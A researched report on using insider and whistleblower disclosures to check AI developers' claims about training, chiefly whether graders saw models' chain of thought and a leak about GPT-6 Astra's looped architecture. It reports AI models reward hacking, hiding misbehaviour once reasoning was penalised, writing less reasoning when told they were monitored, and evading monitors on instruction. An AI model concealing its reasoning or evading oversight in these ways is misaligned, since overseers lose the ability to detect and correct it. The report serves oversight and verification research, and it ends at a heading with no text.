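# Insider and whistleblower disclosure as evidence about how frontier AI models are trained

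## What developers claim about training, and why insiders matter

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a handful of companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies publish blog posts, research papers and system cards (the safety reports that accompany a release) describing how they train and oversee their models. Regulators, customers and journalists rely on these descriptions but mostly cannot check them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), who looked to nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare for better approaches to accountability, attribute this to the companies' lack of transparency about safety measures, testing and governance.

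An insider is anyone who has non-public knowledge of a developer's work through a job or contract. This includes employees, former employees, contractors, data annotators who rate the model's answers, and outside evaluators with access. Insider disclosures are one of the few kinds of evidence about training that don't have to come through the company's own publications.

### How developers train a model

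Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at predicting the next word. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at following instructions or completing tasks.

Later stages of training shape the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm changes the parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader may be a person, a program (such as one that runs the model's code and counts the tests it passes) or another AI model. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses graders of the last kind, language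 models that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward. Developers usually use human feedback to build an automated grader too. Annotators pick the better of two answers, the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, and that model does most of the scoring.

Current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares it to the working someone writes down for a hard maths problem. A model can compute only so much in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and uses that text as input for the next step. Reinforcement learning made the technique powerful. In 2024 OpenAI said it had trained its o1 models with reinforcement learning for "complex reasoning".

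People and other models can read a model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes reward hacking, which means scoring well through a loophole instead of doing the task. The models often spelled out the plan in their reasoning, sometimes with the words "Let's hack", and a second model reading that reasoning could flag it. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning or behaviour. A model is more monitorable if its chain of thought mentions that it is about to cheat.

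### A claim about graders

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it called "initial guidelines". The company proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, in The Indian Express, reports that under one of the guidelines automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

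Some notation helps explain why anyone would want such a rule. Let x be the task, c the chain of thought and y the final answer or action. A grader can score only the outcome, R(x, y), or the reasoning as well, R(x, c, y). In both cases, the training algorithm makes the whole attempt, c and y together, more or less probable according to the score. Reasoning can raise R(x, y) only by leading to a good outcome, but it can also raise R(x, c, y) by how it reads. The easiest way to raise that second score may be to make the reasoning look better without changing the behaviour.

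When OpenAI's researchers penalised "bad thoughts" in their 2025 experiments, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the chain of thought stopped revealing it. They advised developers against putting "strong optimization pressure directly" on the reasoning of frontier models. A few months later, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from several laboratories warned that overseeing models by monitoring their chains of thought may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* lists changes in training procedure, data sources and scale as possible threats. How far anyone should trust this monitoring therefore depends partly on facts about training that outsiders cannot see.

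The guideline covers only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. It also leaves open other ways that training can shape the reasoning. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, an OpenAI researcher said that a developer may optimise the chain of thought indirectly even without applying direct pressure to it. Redwood Research describes two ways this can happen. A developer may train a new model on the outputs of an older one whose reasoning was already unreliable, and rewards for good-looking answers can also affect the reasoning that precedes them. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists the same guideline as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought", which, taken literally, would be a much broader commitment than hiding the reasoning from graders. Anyone who wants to test the claim first has to establish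 which commitment the developer is making.

A guideline also doesn't show what happened in training. "Graders should not see the reasoning" can be sound advice whatever happened in any particular run. According to thezvi, OpenAI is attempting to implement its list, which is not the same as having implemented it. A regulator or auditor would want to test the factual claim that no automated grader saw a given model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. A claimed method is a practice of this kind that a developer says it followed.

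### Four kinds of claim

Developers seldom word their claims so sharply. The three examples here are from OpenAI's publications, but other companies' statements should be read the same way. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that monitoring its models' reasoning "has allowed us to detect misbehavior". In 2026, after finding that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some training runs, it wrote, "We still aim to avoid grading model CoTs during RL training". That November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training".

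The verbs in these claims affect how much they reveal about what happened in training. "Aim to avoid" states an intention, which a developer can still hold after any number of accidents. "Require" states a rule, which a team under deadline may break while it is in force. Only "has allowed" describes something that happened, and it leaves open how much misbehaviour the monitoring missed.

With the wording pinned down, most claims about training fall into one of four kinds:

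1. The developer used a method. OpenAI's statement that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning is an example. A single instance makes such a claim true.
2. The developer used the method throughout. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring requirement for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above the capability of OpenAI's Sol. One unmonitored run would show that practice had fallen short of the rule.
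3. The developer did not do something. The claim about graders belongs here. One grader with the chain of thought in its input would refute it.
4. The method worked. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had "not seen evidence" of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text. Claims like this depend on the quality of the search as well as on the model.

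Readers can easily mistake a developer's claim that it used a method for a claim that it used the method throughout. When OpenAI described its August 2026 changes, it wrote that monitoring "has long been an important part" of how it develops models. In the next sentence, it said this effort had centred on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Both statements can be true, but a reader who remembers only the first will credit OpenAI with broader monitoring than it claimed.

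Claims that a method worked, or that a change did no harm, are the hardest to verify because they are claims about causes. GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The Stack reported that OpenAI was confident that changes to the model's architecture had not caused the drop. Inc. Russia, summarising a study by OpenAI researchers of models from GPT-5 to Astra, lists architectural decisions, training methods and growing capability among the causes of declining transparency. The two statements may be compatible, since the first concerns one model and the second a series of models. But an outsider cannot rerun the training with the old architecture to test whether the changes caused the drop.

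### What a released model leaves open

Tests on a released model provide some evidence of whether a training method worked, because an evaluator can set traps for the model and watch what it does. But they are weak evidence of how the model was trained.

Part of the problem is that outsiders can't see everything a model writes. According to *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI's users normally see final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the model's interactions with tools. The company withholds the full chain of thought because a competitor or malicious actor could train another model on it. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered the protected reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. This secrecy has a legitimate reason, but it leaves outsiders with less of the text whose training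 history is in question.

Full access would not settle the matter either, because a harmless model and a model that had learned in training to leave certain things out would both be expected to produce innocuous reasoning. In an example from Redwood Research, the chain of thought mentions a power-seeking goal in one transcript out of a thousand, and the grader penalizes only those transcripts. Training could then remove the mentions without changing the model's score on a standard monitorability test. Redwood's reviewer thought it unlikely that training had suppressed anything so alarming in the OpenAI models under review, and put the chance at perhaps 3%, but the public evidence could not rule it out.

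The developer's published report helps more, but the developer decides how much it reveals. Redwood's review is a useful test because the conditions were unusually good: OpenAI shared a draft, discussed it at length and added answers to the most important questions. The reviewer mostly agreed with the company's analysis. But the report left out the scale of the reinforcement learning, which he considered the most important missing fact because a weak pressure on the reasoning may matter in a very large run and have a negligible effect in a small one. OpenAI treats that number as commercially sensitive, though he remarked that the people who wrote the report "definitely know it". OpenAI staff also told him that they thought a worrying scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. He concluded that the report looked very reasonable to a reader who assumes the best about what it omits,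 but was "absolutely not convincing" to one who assumes that a company selects its evidence.

An engineer who set up a grader, or read its logs, can say whether the training software passed it the model's chain of thought in that run. One well-documented run in which it did is enough to refute the claim that no grader ever received the reasoning. An engineer's report that it didn't is weaker evidence, because it covers only the runs that the engineer knew about. Insiders may know little more than outsiders about whether a method worked, and they can be late to learn even plain facts. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had accidentally received the chain of thought only when it built a system to scan past runs for such cases.

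### Disclosures, warnings and leaks

A disclosure is an insider's statement of a specific non-public fact that can in principle be checked, while a warning is an insider's judgement that something is dangerous or badly run, without such a fact. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has given an example of each. He made a disclosure when he stated that the depth of Astra's computation, roughly how much it can work out before it must write something down, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Someone with access to the architecture could confirm or refute that. He gave a warning when he wrote on the company's blog that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought was diminishing. The warning may be more important, but an auditor can do less with it directly, beyond treating it as a reason to look for facts.

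The example also shows that an insider can disclose information without being in conflict with the employer. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

Whether the law protects an insider who discloses something depends on the route as well as the content. A leak is a disclosure of confidential information, often anonymous, outside the channels that the employer or the law provides. Pachocki's remark about depth was a response to a leak. Hashim recounts that an anonymous source had told *The Information*, a technology news outlet, about the technique behind Astra. A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids the employer to punish someone for making. For example, an engineer might find that a grader had been reading the chain of thought, contrary to the company's published statement, and report this to a public authority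 named in a whistleblower statute. The report is a protected disclosure if the statute covers that engineer and that kind of fact. The same facts would be just as true if the engineer sent them to a reporter, but the engineer might then have no protection.

Anyone judging a claim about training first needs to establish who could have known, because a confident account of the graders from someone who never had access to them is weak evidence. The next step is to check what insiders have said before and whether it held up. The third is to consider the contracts and fear of reprisal that deter people from speaking, since silence is informative only if people were free to speak. The fourth is to look at the channel, which determines who hears a report, whether anyone can follow it up and what the speaker risks. All four steps are needed to decide sensibly how much weight a report, or the lack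 of one, should carry.

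## Who inside a laboratory knows how a model was trained

Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and their jobs give them very different views of its training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors that developers list in their own papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out some people who could know of a violation, such as product and data-centre staff. A regulator therefore learns little from hearing that a source "worked on the model". To find out what a grader received, the regulator has to ask what the source's job let them see.

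One witness can also mix first-hand knowledge with general impressions. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He had spent three years on the technical staff, so he was describing access he had himself. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. That is a judgement about many decisions across the company, some of which he probably learned of from colleagues.

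### Roles and records

The table below lists the evidence that people in seven roles could usually give about the claim that no automated grader saw the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. An environment here is a set of tasks together with the software that runs and scores them. Companies divide the work differently, so the table is only a guide to what to ask.

| Role | Sees first-hand | Usually hears from others | Could point to |
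|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning engineer | How the environments they build send attempts to a grader | What other teams' environments send | Reward code, grader prompts, run configurations |
| Infrastructure staff | Which runs took place, on which version of the code, and what the system stored | What a team wanted its grader to reward | Run configurations, logs of grader inputs |
| Safety evaluator | The model's reasoning and behaviour in tests | How training produced them | Test transcripts, monitorability scores |
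| Data annotator at a vendor | The answers on the screen and the rating guidelines | What the developer does with the ratings | Guidelines, task instructions |
| Policy or communications writer | Drafts of the public statement and the changes to them | Whether the statement is true | Draft history, engineers' comments |
| Executive | Decisions, and the briefings behind them | Nearly all technical detail | Approvals, minutes, incident reports |
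| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company grants access to, often only the model | How the company trained it | Their own test results, correspondence with the company |

The top two rows list the records that would settle the matter. Reward code is the program that obtains a score for a finished attempt. When the grader is an AI model, the code sends it a grader prompt, a set of instructions with a blank for the material to be scored. A prompt that asks the grader to judge "the response" proves little, because the code may fill the blank with the response and all the reasoning that preceded it. The run configuration shows which graders and which version of the code a particular run used. Logs of the grader's inputs are better evidence than any of these because they show what the grader received. If the developer didn't keep those logs, someone has to reconstruct the inputs from the code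 and configuration.

An auditor with access to the reward code and the grader can also test whether the grader receives the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests sampling attempts at random, replacing the chain of thought c with other reasoning c′ while keeping the task x and the answer y fixed, and checking whether the score changes. If the score moves by more than its normal random variation, the grader must be receiving the reasoning. If it doesn't, the auditor still needs to inspect the grader's inputs, because a grader may receive the reasoning and mostly ignore it.

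Safety evaluators mostly study what training produced rather than how the training was done. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability test suite, along with code for computing the score. Outside evaluators can now run many of the same tests as OpenAI's own evaluators, but neither group can learn from these tests what the reward code sent to a grader during training, months earlier.

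Annotators know what the company told them to reward, while many engineers may never have read those guidelines. Suppose the company instructs annotators to mark down any answer that sounds unsure. An annotator who discloses that guideline gives outsiders a checkable fact about how the developer collected human feedback, which a published statement of the model's intended values doesn't provide. The annotator can't say how much weight the ratings had in training, or whether the developer discarded them.

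An annotator can offer only a lead on the running claim. If the annotators' screen showed the model's reasoning beside its answer, the preference model (the automated grader trained on their choices) may have received the reasoning too, and an auditor would know which reward code to request. If the screen showed only the answer, the annotator still couldn't rule out that another grader received the reasoning. Baker and colleagues list employees who would know about violations, including finance staff and those who supply electricity, but they don't mention annotators.

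The communications writer and the executive usually depend on what others tell them, but they can know things that engineers don't. A writer may remember that an engineer objected to the words "we never" and that the company published "we aim to avoid" instead. That shows that someone had doubts, and who it was, though it doesn't establish what the grader saw. An executive can say what the company knew when it made a decision, which may be less than outsiders assume. Anthropic has admitted that when it first decided to deploy its Claude Mythos Preview model internally, it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed".

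### When the developer did not know

That admission appears in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, which also reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The error affected only three parts of the training mix: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models. Anthropic didn't know whether this had significantly changed how the model reasons, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason opaquely.

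The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so Redwood Research concluded that it had gone unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had also made an earlier error of this kind, which exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

The chains of thought of an older model, Claude Opus 4, had also been exposed to oversight during training. Redwood Research thinks this happened because Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning. An engineer who has never heard of a rule can honestly say they didn't break it, so "What did your grader receive?" is a better question for an insider than "Did you follow the policy on chains of thought?" The answer to the first question doesn't depend on whether the engineer knew about the policy.

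OpenAI found its own cases by scanning past training runs, as described earlier. According to Redwood Research, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, though OpenAI's report did not make clear how much of the model's reinforcement learning that percentage covered. OpenAI's monitorability score had stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training, so a safety evaluator who relied on it would have had no reason to suspect a problem. OpenAI also reran the training of a sister model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

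Well-informed outsiders had formed a different impression. In its earlier post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in not optimising against its models' chains of thought, and added that it had heard some people at OpenAI were putting a lot of effort into this. They may well have been, but people can work hard to avoid a mistake and still make one that nobody has found yet. A colleague who passes on reports of their effort in good faith can easily leave the listener believing that it worked.

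Anthropic's account also shows how a sincere witness could be wrong. Besides the technical error, the company listed another exception to its practice of not training against chains of thought. It had used transcripts from earlier models for supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, and filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of those transcripts. This is consistent with the running claim, because the filters weren't graders in reinforcement learning (RL). But an engineer who knew only the RL code might sincerely and wrongly say that nothing in training ever selected for how the reasoning looked.

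### Why nobody can easily vouch for "never"

The report's running example is a claim about every episode of every RL run that produced the model. Nobody reads that many transcripts, so a person who says something "never" happened is relying partly on a sample of them and partly on what other people have told them.

Some arithmetic shows how far a sample can go. Suppose an error exposes the reasoning in a share p of episodes, and someone inspects the grader's input in n episodes chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one exposed episode is

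1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Redwood Research thought that auditing 100 random samples would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% error, provided the auditor knew to look for exposed reasoning. At that rate, 100 random episodes have a more than 99.9% chance of including at least one with the error. The chance is about 78% for an error that affects 1.5% of episodes, and at most 1% for the earlier Opus 4.6 error, which affected fewer than 0.01%. Even at a rate of 0.01%, an auditor would need to inspect about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of catching an error.

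The formula assumes random sampling, but an engineer mostly reads the output of environments that their own team built. Anthropic's error was confined to three areas, so somebody who had inspected ten thousand grader inputs from other areas would not have found it. They could have given a regulator an honest, detailed and confident assurance that was false of the model as a whole. The number of transcripts a witness has read is therefore less informative than which parts of training the transcripts came from.

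Redwood Research suggested, in what it called wild speculation, how this could happen repeatedly at one company. Many groups build environments in parallel, each can make the same mistake, and nobody is directly responsible for checking them all. If that is right, every team but one may be able to vouch truthfully for its own work. More witnesses help only if they cover more of the training. Ten engineers from one team may have read the same code, and if they all trust the same assurance from the infrastructure group, they amount to one source on everything outside their own environments.

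People who have searched the whole training run are best placed to support a claim that something never happened in it. Someone who operated a scan like OpenAI's could say which runs it covered, how it recognised exposed reasoning, and which logs were missing. Such a search needn't take much work. Redwood Research, an outsider, estimated that noticing Anthropic's error when it first occurred should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch faulty environments somewhat reliably before training would take a couple of person-weeks. If a developer makes the claim but can't name anyone who carried out a search, the claim is evidence of what the developer intended, not of what happened in training.

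Some of the relevant people may be easier to find than the published documents suggest. In the paragraph of its public risk update that reports the extent of the grader error, Anthropic notes that it removed some content to protect intellectual property. It wrote that its internal Stress-Testing Team and its technical employees more broadly can read the redacted text, and that some external reviewers would also get access. Any of them could tell an authorised investigator whether the missing text changes the published account of the error, although those who never worked on the reward code would know about the error itself only second-hand.

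### Interviews and whistleblowers in verification proposals

Researchers studying how states might verify an international agreement on AI have considered at some length what staff could reveal. Their problem is harder in one respect, because they assume that a government or company is determined to hide a violation. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence. These layers work because large groups have difficulty keeping a secret.

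A violation is harder to hide when more people know about it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is then about 87% if 100 people know, but under 10% if only five do. An employer who wants to hide something therefore has good reason to limit how many people know. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists secrecy measures and minimising the size of the organisation among the ways to evade whistleblowing.

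Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, an employee checks the company's declarations about their own work, and doesn't need to know that a violation has taken place. The company loads its declarations, which can include training code, onto a computer, and the employee reads the relevant parts. Representatives of the company and the inspectors supervise but can't see the screen. The inspectors take away only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files that lets them check whether the company has declared the same thing elsewhere. In the running example, an engineer could check a declaration that a grader received only final answers against the reward code they remember writing.

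The engineer then needs a safe way to report a mismatch. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company periodically send relevant staff to a building that the inspectors control, because a government could watch an employee's screen or tamper with their computer. All visits would last equally long so that a whistleblower's wouldn't stand out. If the company sent impostors or left out key people, those who attended could reveal it.

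Wasil and colleagues describe an inspection in which inspectors would visit a developer, review its code, audit documents and training transcripts, and hold semi-structured interviews with key staff about security-relevant concerns. This seems the right combination for a claim about graders, since an interviewee can tell the inspectors which code to open, and the inspectors can use the code to correct errors in the interviewee's memory. A company could respond by concealing code or moving the work to an organisation that hasn't registered as an AI developer.

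A national government could adopt a version of this without a treaty. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposes that a US agency regularly interview employees of frontier AI companies about worrying capabilities, safety plans and safety culture. It also raises the possibility of placing government auditors inside the companies, where they would have privileged access to security-relevant information and attend staff meetings. The interview questions it lists would mostly elicit warnings, while an auditor who can ask for a run configuration on the spot is more likely to obtain a disclosure.

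Several of these proposals suggest that governments could adopt personnel-based methods soonest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible in less than a year. Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which explicitly gives inspectors the right to question a facility's personnel, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out. The same work argues that AI research is harder to detect than the activities covered by past agreements, because it needs relatively few chips and has little other physical footprint. That makes researchers more important as a source, and some of them would be taking a serious risk by speaking out. Asylum is usually based on persecution, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*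 (2025) notes that a further agreement may be needed before whistleblowing about AI legally qualifies as a cause of persecution.

In a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective interviews and whistleblower programmes are. The effectiveness of interviews depends on whether people who are hiding something can lie convincingly. Better lie detection would help, but they decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. The effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people know what is being hidden and how loyal they are. Financial rewards might persuade more of these people to speak but might also encourage false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can independently confirm a report.

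A more basic difficulty in applying these ideas to the running claim is that most of them rely on finding people who know about a violation and persuading or helping them to talk. Before Anthropic and OpenAI discovered their errors, there may have been no such people. Even with a perfect lie detector, inspectors who interviewed every engineer might have heard only honest denials. Having employees check declarations works better because it can expose an error that nobody has recognised as one, but the engineer who reads the declaration must know what the code does.

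*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) relies on records instead. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights (its parameters), and the developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove to inspectors how it had produced those weights. The scheme is meant to catch large training runs that break agreed rules. It would help answer a question about graders only if the developer's records included what the reward code had passed to the graders.

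Evidence about training may have to come more from records in future. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could leave fewer people involved in AI development and make asking them less useful. Redwood Research expects mistakes like Anthropic's to become more likely as developers hand more of the work to AI systems, which tend to do well on whatever training might check and can miss errors of this kind.

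## What insiders have disclosed so far, and how it held up

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used a technique that would make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source had identified the technique as "recurrent depth". OpenAI published Astra's system card two days later and a research paper on related questions ten weeks later, so outsiders can now check much of the source's account against these documents.

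The disclosure was about the model's architecture (how its layers of computation fit together), not its graders. But someone judging a report about graders would probably face the same difficulties, including an unnamed source and a company that answers only part of the question.

### How recurrent depth works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes information through a stack of layers, each of which applies its own mathematical operations. A conventional model goes through the stack once per token, so if a problem needs more steps than the stack has layers, the model has to continue the work in its chain of thought.

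A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one before it produces any text. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* that the model runs the same block of layers several times, feeding the block's output directly back in as input. This output is a long list of numbers, which researchers sometimes call "neuralese" because the model can use it but people can't read it.

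Suppose a model has L layers and runs a block of k of them r times instead of once. The number of layers that information passes through before the model writes a token, called the depth, is then

D = L + (r − 1)k.

The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times. Its depth is 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, the same as an ordinary eight-layer model's.

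Looping is attractive because it adds depth without adding parameters. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* gives the example of a model that runs through 100 layers twice, which might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, a looped layer is still worth less than a new one, because a new layer adds room for knowledge, while a loop only lets the model apply its existing knowledge again.

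The safety concern is how much a model can work out between one written token and the next. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a harmful plot that takes 1,000 layers' worth of processing to devise. A model with a depth of 100 would have to write down its progress about ten times, and a monitor could catch the plot at any of those points. A model with a depth of 1,000 might not have to write anything down. On this argument, the concern depends on depth, so a very deep model without loops would be just as worrying as a looped one.

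### What the source disclosed

The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth and that this technique makes the model reveal less of its thinking. Anyone with access to the code could check the first claim by looking at which layers the model repeats and how many times. Reading the code would not settle the second claim, because it is about cause and effect.

Hashim quotes The Information describing its source as someone "with knowledge of Astra's development". Readers could not tell from this whether the source was a researcher who designed the loop, an engineer who runs the model on OpenAI's chips, or a manager who heard about it in a briefing.

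Still, an insider is more likely to be right about a model's architecture than about its graders. Every copy of Astra has the same basic design, so someone who has seen it once knows whether it contains a loop. The people who run the model need to know too, because looping changes how much computation each token takes. But no single person is likely to have seen everything the graders received, as the errors at Anthropic and OpenAI showed.

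Other outlets soon repeated the claim. In Fortune on 3 September, Kahn stated as fact that OpenAI had used the method, but he credited The Information with the discovery and named no second source for the design. Articles that repeat the same leak don't corroborate it, because corroboration has to come from a source independent of the person who made the original report. On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still called the accounts of the architecture "rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

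Reactions from former employees are even easier to mistake for corroboration. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, was also alarmed. Both knew a great deal about OpenAI, but they were reacting to what The Information had published, as Adler's "if" made explicit. A regulator can use their reactions to judge how serious the claim would be, but they don't make it more likely to be true.

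At least one version of the claim was too strong. The introduction to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's article, says The Information reported that the design would make some or even all of the model's reasoning invisible. According to Understanding AI, Astra can often answer easier problems directly but still writes a chain of thought for harder ones, so not all of its reasoning is invisible.

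### What OpenAI did and did not confirm

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post.

Kahn's account of the reply goes further. He reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the looped design to keep the model's reasoning legible. This is close to a confirmation that OpenAI uses the design, although it comes from a journalist's paraphrase and not a technical document. OpenAI's statement to The Stack that changes to the architecture had not caused the fall in monitorability also implies that there were changes, but doesn't identify them.

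Pachocki's figure doesn't confirm the leak by itself, because it would be equally true of a model with no loop. OpenAI has not published the number of layers in GPT-4. If it was 120, as Astral Codex Ten guessed, a depth of 240 would satisfy Pachocki's statement. Astra could reach that depth with 120 layers that each run twice, with 180 layers of which a block of 60 runs twice, or with 240 layers that each run once.

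Pachocki's figure rules out the design that people feared most, in which a model keeps passing its internal state round the loop until it has solved the whole problem. As Hashim points out, GPT-4 could not do much in one step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning. But the public has only Pachocki's word for this. He is well placed to know, but he also has an obvious interest in reassuring people. An auditor could quickly check the figure against the architecture.

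Using GPT-4 as the baseline also leaves a gap. GPT-4 came out in 2023, but Astra's system card compares Astra with much more recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater depth might explain why Astra is harder to monitor than Sol if Sol is only half as deep, but not if the two are equally deep, and Pachocki's statement is compatible with either.

Many of the critics worried more about what would follow Astra than about Astra itself. Several experts told Kahn they feared that OpenAI would normalize the technique and that other companies would take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". If Astral Codex Ten is right about depth, that standard should limit D rather than ban looping, because a company could comply with a ban on looping by stacking many more ordinary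 layers.

Developers don't already loop models without limit, for technical reasons. Each extra pass uses computing power that could go to more written reasoning. Models also learn to reason partly from human text, which teaches them to think in words, and Astral Codex Ten argues that developers can't yet train them to solve hard problems without thinking in words. These obstacles don't commit OpenAI to limiting loops, and either could weaken as methods improve.

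### What Astra's tests showed

OpenAI wrote in the system card that Astra "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", as Understanding AI reports. OpenAI explained in another passage, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. So the source was right that Astra would be harder to monitor. Outsiders would have learned this from the system card two days later anyway, but they probably would not have learned that OpenAI had changed the architecture in a way that might help explain the decrease.

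The system card also covered chain-of-thought controllability, which is how well a model can alter its own reasoning when told to. OpenAI ran more than 13,000 tasks to measure it. Financial Express gives the results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Followed instructions to modify its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

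In March 2026, OpenAI reported that several frontier models scored low on controlling their reasoning on request. It called this good news because such models may also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. OpenAI also found that control fell quickly as models did more thinking before they answered. The figures therefore need to compare chains of similar length, since Astra might otherwise have scored higher simply by writing less.

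These figures are poor evidence for the leaked explanation. Controllability had already risen almost tenfold between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to Understanding AI, OpenAI introduced recurrent depth only with Astra, so something else evidently caused the earlier rise. Recurrent depth may still have contributed to the later rise, which was larger in percentage points, at about 45 against 14.

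Other results are closer to what the source described. In some tests, Astra wrote substantially less reasoning when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its chain of thought. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning, only tool calls. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, its monitorability fell further. OpenAI cautioned, according to Financial Express, that these results don't mean Astra routinely deceives users. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as Sol.

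Understanding AI also cites an independent test of how well models reason without a chain of thought. Astra's odds of completing a task were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Its success rate was higher by a smaller factor. For example, a model that completes 20% of tasks has odds of 0.25 (0.2/0.8), and 8.6 times those odds is 2.15, or a success rate of about 68%. That is still a very large improvement in the ability that recurrent depth should help with most, but a more capable model might improve at it without any loop.

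### Did looping cause the drop?

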